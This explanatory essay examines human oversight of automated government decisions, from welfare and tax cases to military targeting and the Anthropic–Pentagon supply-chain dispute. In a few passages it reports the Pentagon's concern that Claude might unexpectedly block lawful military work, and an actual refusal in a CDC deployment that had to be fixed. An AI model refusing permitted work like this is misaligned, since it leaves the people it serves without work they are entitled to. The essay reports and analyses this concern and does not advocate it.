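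The main practical obstacle to the council's plan was a threat by teachers' unions not to help select pupils for 240 places. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, wrote that the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". There was no sign that the minister had considered whether head teachers would go on refusing if the government let the council proceed, and he lost the case.

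Lawyers now speak of a "duty of sufficient inquiry", according to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (2023). A caseworker who signs a refusal without opening the file would have trouble showing that they had met this duty, and a department that adopts a system without asking how often it is wrong might too. Robodebt's designers did worse by dropping the step in which staff asked employers when a person had worked.

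Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers by a UK Supreme Court judge, explains how other old rules might apply. Officials with a discretionary power may not hand it to someone else without authority, and a court has ruled against a home secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. A minister's power to act through officials does not necessarily extend to acting through software. Sales thinks that using an automated system could be lawful if a person can show that they:

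- exercised meaningful oversight
- had the authority and competence to change the decision
- considered all the relevant data.

Sales also wants courts to ask whether the official considered how accurate the system is in practice, and how much weight to give facts the algorithm leaves out. These are sensible questions, but a lecture does not bind courts, and judges have had few chances to develop the law. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a 2026 High Court judgment about the police was the first in more than five years to discuss the use of AI in public decisions.

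The duty to inquire also has limits. Judges check how an official reached a decision and do not usually substitute their own. In such cases they rarely hear witnesses or order the government to disclose documents, so a claimant may never see how the software works. Sales expects courts to need more expert evidence and perhaps cross-examination, which will take time and money that someone refused a benefit is unlikely to have. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has made automated decisions by public bodies one of its new projects.

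### A decision that nobody made

Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and treats each decision as the official's own. The official is legally responsible for the decision without having to know that it exists. This rule at least gives the claimant a decision to appeal.

Where no such law applies, an automated letter may have no legal force. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 a tax officer typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer produced a letter that went out without the officer reading it. The letter said the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from a bank and paid the full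 amount on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake, and cancelled only part of the remaining interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter did not count as a decision because the officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, wrongly believing that cancelling so much needed a more senior official's approval.

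Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought this idea of a decision was becoming "an artefact of the past", because computers were already making decisions in bulk without human thought. Kerr also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an agency could disown a letter by saying its officer had meant something else. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Kerr doubted they would be rare, given how much officials and computers now depend on each other. Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that later in 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear an appeal because it had too little chance of success.

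Kerr's argument about incentives is stronger. Requiring human thought is supposed to protect people from machines, but here it let the agency disown its own letter. An agency that can choose when to stand by its computer's output has less reason to check that output before sending it. The majority's rule might sometimes help citizens too, since someone could argue that a refusal no official had read was not a decision either. But they would have to prove what an official was thinking, and the agency has most of the evidence.

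### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build AI systems as well as how agencies use them. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes many systems used for benefits, policing, asylum and courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

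Under Article 14, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the Los Angeles caseworkers would still have had no policy manual to check the chatbot's answers against.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but in June the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed to delay them, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. A welfare agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more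 than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. The GDPR's rules already apply.

### Do oversight laws protect bad systems?

Ben Green, who reviewed 41 human oversight policies, argues that these policies can do harm as well as fail. A government can answer complaints about an inaccurate or biased algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. The policy then makes a flawed system look acceptable without improving it. It also shifts blame from the officials who bought the system and the company that built it to a front-line worker who had no say in buying or building it.

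How agencies and courts behave lends this some support. The US Department of Homeland Security exempted tools from the "principal basis" rules because staff also took part in the decisions, and the court in *Loomis* let judges keep using a secret risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. An agency that relied on caseworkers to catch errors, for example, would need to test whether they do. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

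Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve people. Sales argues that a hearing lets someone feel listened to by another human being, who can acknowledge what they have been through. Using a model to predict behaviour from the past may also fail to respect people's ability to change. Sales wants humans to act as "safety-valves" in areas such as welfare and social housing, where following a rule exactly can produce an unfair result. Dutch prosecutors lost that role when speeding fines became automatic.

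Defenders can also point to places where oversight has worked, such as Allegheny County's hotline. These cases are evidence that people are not bound to fail at it.

These replies are good reasons to give people real hearings and officials real discretion, but they do not justify requiring a signature. A caseworker who approves every draft is unlikely to listen to the claimant or find the error. Green's demand for evidence would help distinguish real oversight from a routine signature. Democratic approval is a less certain safeguard, since the Dutch parliament left the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place for years.

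### South Africa's relief grant

A court can do more than correct one person's case. In 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for working-age adults with little or no income. The grant later paid R370 a month, about US$20. People had to apply online, and computers checked their details against government databases and their bank accounts. Anyone who appeared to receive more than R624 a month did not qualify, and money from a relative could count as income. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence, so the appeal repeated the check against the same kind of records.

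Suppose a woman's brother sends her R700 to pay for a funeral. The system detects R700 entering her account and refuses her the grant. She cannot explain the payment on appeal, because the appeal covers only the records used to refuse her. A human reviewer who followed the rules would also refuse her.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that much of the scheme was unconstitutional, including the online-only applications, the way the checks treated money in people's accounts as income, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. The court's decision addressed the rules behind every refusal, whereas the Australian tribunal had corrected Robodebt debts one at a time.

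The government then sought leave to appeal, which under South African law normally suspends a court's order until the appeal process ends. The judges had the authority to overrule the system, but someone with almost no income could still face the same checks for as long as the government kept the case going.

### A minister made of software

Albania seemed to go further than any of these countries in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would take charge of awarding government contracts and make the process free of corruption. Diella later appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and delivered a speech.

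The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and Albania's constitution limits ministerial posts to people who could sit in parliament, so formal authority stayed with the prime minister. Australia's social security law gives software more legal power than Albania's decree did, because a program's output can take effect as an official decision before anyone has seen it.

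Diella could still gain effective authority if officials routinely accepted its choice of contractor. The people who set its criteria and control its data would then have much influence over who won contracts, and if someone could bribe them, replacing a minister with software would not remove the opportunity for corruption. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors investigating suspected tender-rigging had senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest.

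A parliament could go further and pass a law, or amend the constitution, to let an AI system award contracts in its own name. That would give the system formal authority, but not necessarily final authority. Parliament could still repeal the law and a court could still cancel a contract, as long as officials obeyed parliament and the courts and knew how to award contracts without the system.

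## Armed force: target approval and control of the supplier

A mistaken killing in war can't be undone the way a court can cancel a badly awarded contract, so any human check on a machine's advice has to come before the strike, often within minutes. Governments keep most of the details secret, so the public knows about these checks mainly from anonymous officers, official statements and lawsuits.

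### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a machine-learning system called Lavender that gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

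According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were right, and then let staff adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer, who described their role as a "stamp of approval", reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

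At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants. Suppose 500 of them were women. An officer who checked only each target's sex, and never made a mistake, would remove the women and approve the other 3,200 people. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or people who shared a militant's name. Nobody could spot such errors by checking whether the target was male.

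Commanders also made decisions that applied to thousands of cases at once, such as choosing the score above which someone became a target. Lowering that score produced more targets. The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People therefore still decided how much killing to accept, even where the software largely determined whom to attack.

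The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to verify each target independently.

No outsider has been able to check either account. The officers' testimony is credible partly because they were describing their own questionable conduct, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one anonymous officer talking about one period of the war, so it is not a reliable average. The military's rules do not show what analysts did under pressure.

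### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American rule on this subject is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

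The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before the military starts using them. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military has an urgent need.

The important word in the directive is "appropriate", and in 2018 the US government told a United Nations group that no single level of human judgement suits every situation. A captain might order a ship's defences to shoot down any incoming missile for the next ten minutes. The captain decides where, when and against what to use force, but doesn't approve each shot. This makes sense when missiles arrive faster than a person can react. The same arrangement would be far more dangerous for choosing human targets in a city, but the directive sets no minimum time or standard of evidence that would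 rule it out.

Its special reviews also apply to weapons that select their own targets, not to software that recommends targets to people. If an analyst approves a name in 20 seconds and a pilot drops the bomb, the weapon is not autonomous. But the software may still have effectively chosen the target, with the analyst's approval only a formality.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States used AI to help choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran. McNamee, summarising a Washington Post report, describes the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses large amounts of classified data. It suggested targets in real time and ranked them by priority. Maven contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026), an interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Maven, reports that language models let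 the military process five times as many targets a day.

According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. Scientific American notes that Claude summarised information and could not fire a weapon. Both statements are about formal authority. To learn who had effective authority, outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected and how often the ones they approved turned out to be mistakes. The military has not published these figures.

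A fivefold increase does not prove that officers were rubber-stamping. A team that had ten minutes per target would have two if its workload grew fivefold, unless it got more staff. But the software may do work that used to take most of the ten minutes, such as finding the relevant reports. Whether Maven helps or harms depends on whether officers can and do check its suggestions against the underlying intelligence, as the law students checked theirs against the case file.

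### Two exclusions

The government was trying to get rid of Claude while it was being used in the war. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts how the dispute began, mostly from undisputed facts.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

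Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can already collect information on people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits. An AI system could read all of this information, which is too much for any person to read.

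The Pentagon's best argument was about unclear cases. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said that both categories had considerable grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's answer during an operation.

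On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to comply. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

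Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

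The president's order allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude during the six-month transition. Some headlines nevertheless presented Claude's use in Iran as a breach of the order, including *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026).

### One designation falls and the other stands

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the newer law.

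| | Older procurement law | 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal trial court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| The risk covered | An adversary sabotages or subverts a system | Any person manipulates a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
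| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's rights | Lawful to give notice afterwards |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but held that the government had gone much further and unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government's behaviour did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential, Michael had continued to negotiate, and agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

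By then the government had retreated from part of Hegseth's announcement. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

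Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic could be a risk even if it restricted Claude with "noble intentions". It also held that Hegseth could end all dealings with the company instead of investigating every possible use of Claude. The majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

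Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law's definition of a risk includes words such as "sabotage", and she thought that "manipulate", when used alongside them, must mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions in a contract. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being legally deemed a national security threat.

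The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws, because the laws' definitions differ, but they disagree about the government's motive. Hegseth had tied his threat directly to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that Anthropic had become a greater risk by acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin's view.

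On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

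### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. A company that could do that would have close to final authority over the operation, whatever the terms of its contract.

The evidence before Lin suggested otherwise. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before use. The two exclusions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not have seen the military break them.

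The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old model forever. Anthropic trains each new version and could make it refuse work that the military considers lawful. The opinion notes that there had already been refusals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the refusal that Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

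The majority was right that a supplier gains influence with every new version, but this is also true of Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, also called the technology "a fundamental black box" when the appeal was argued in May. Excluding Anthropic removed a supplier the government did not trust, but the Pentagon still has to rely on models whose inner workings it cannot fully inspect.

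### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon did stop using Claude, but more slowly than it had planned. In early March it told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all of the work on Maven. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the military had already replaced Claude without affecting operations. Sankar has an interest in saying so, since Palantir sells Maven.

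The delay shows how dependent the military had become. Until recently, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael describing a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they relied on one company and had no alternative. Scientific American explains that engineers have to remove a model from each system separately, and that its replacement must first pass security reviews. Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so officers who had learned to spot Claude's would have to learn to spot its replacement's.

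OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI supplied the replacements, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's coverage. Michael told reporters that officers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, and that he wanted the military to have several.

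The state could therefore dismiss a supplier, even during a war, but it did not reduce its use of AI. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Here a person ordered all their subordinates to use AI, just as ICE's leaders used software to direct their officers.

Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, and Forethought recommends it as a safeguard against AI-enabled coups. The safeguard would be weaker if every supplier had to accept the same terms. The Pentagon could still choose between companies, but no company could refuse a use that the government considered lawful.

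### Which people set the terms

Anthropic wanted its contract to limit two uses of Claude, and Hegseth wanted the government to decide how Claude was used. Nobody in the dispute wanted Claude to make the final decision. The outcome supports Thompson's prediction that a state would not tolerate a company that set terms for its military, though the government neither destroyed Anthropic nor made it submit.

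Hegseth had a strong democratic argument, since nobody had elected Anthropic's executives. A country would also be in trouble if each of its suppliers could decide which operations were acceptable. Anthropic's position is easier to defend as a refusal to sell than as a claim to authority over government decisions, because a company that says openly what its product may not be used for leaves the government free to buy another, as the Pentagon did.

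However, "all lawful uses" gives citizens only as much protection as the law does. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so the department can revise it without asking Congress. If Anthropic is right, surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The limits in Anthropic's contract had filled some of these gaps, at least on paper. When the Pentagon removed them, it took decisions about permitted uses back from a company's executives, but Congress had not made those decisions either.

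Courts did hold the government somewhat accountable. Judge Lin forced it to produce its reasons, which amounted to a four-page memo, and stopped it from extending a military dispute to the whole government. The public might never have heard of the "all lawful uses" demand if Anthropic had quietly agreed to it. Even with the dispute in public, some details emerged only because journalists went to court. Biddle, for example, did so to obtain records of the military's dealings with four AI companies (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

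### Licences for chips

Governments can control the supply of AI more directly through the chips that run it. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips for use in data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries' data centres without having to import them.

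This is a clear case of a state commanding companies. The government could require permission for the equipment, so it did not have to persuade anyone about how AI should be used. Chips are also easier to control this way than models, because only a few companies make chips, while models are easily copied.

The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that one of them, Moonshot, expected to need a year or more between major models, about twice as long as before, if it lost all access to these data centres. But Moonshot could still use and improve its existing models, and a licence for chips gives American officials no say over what those models do.
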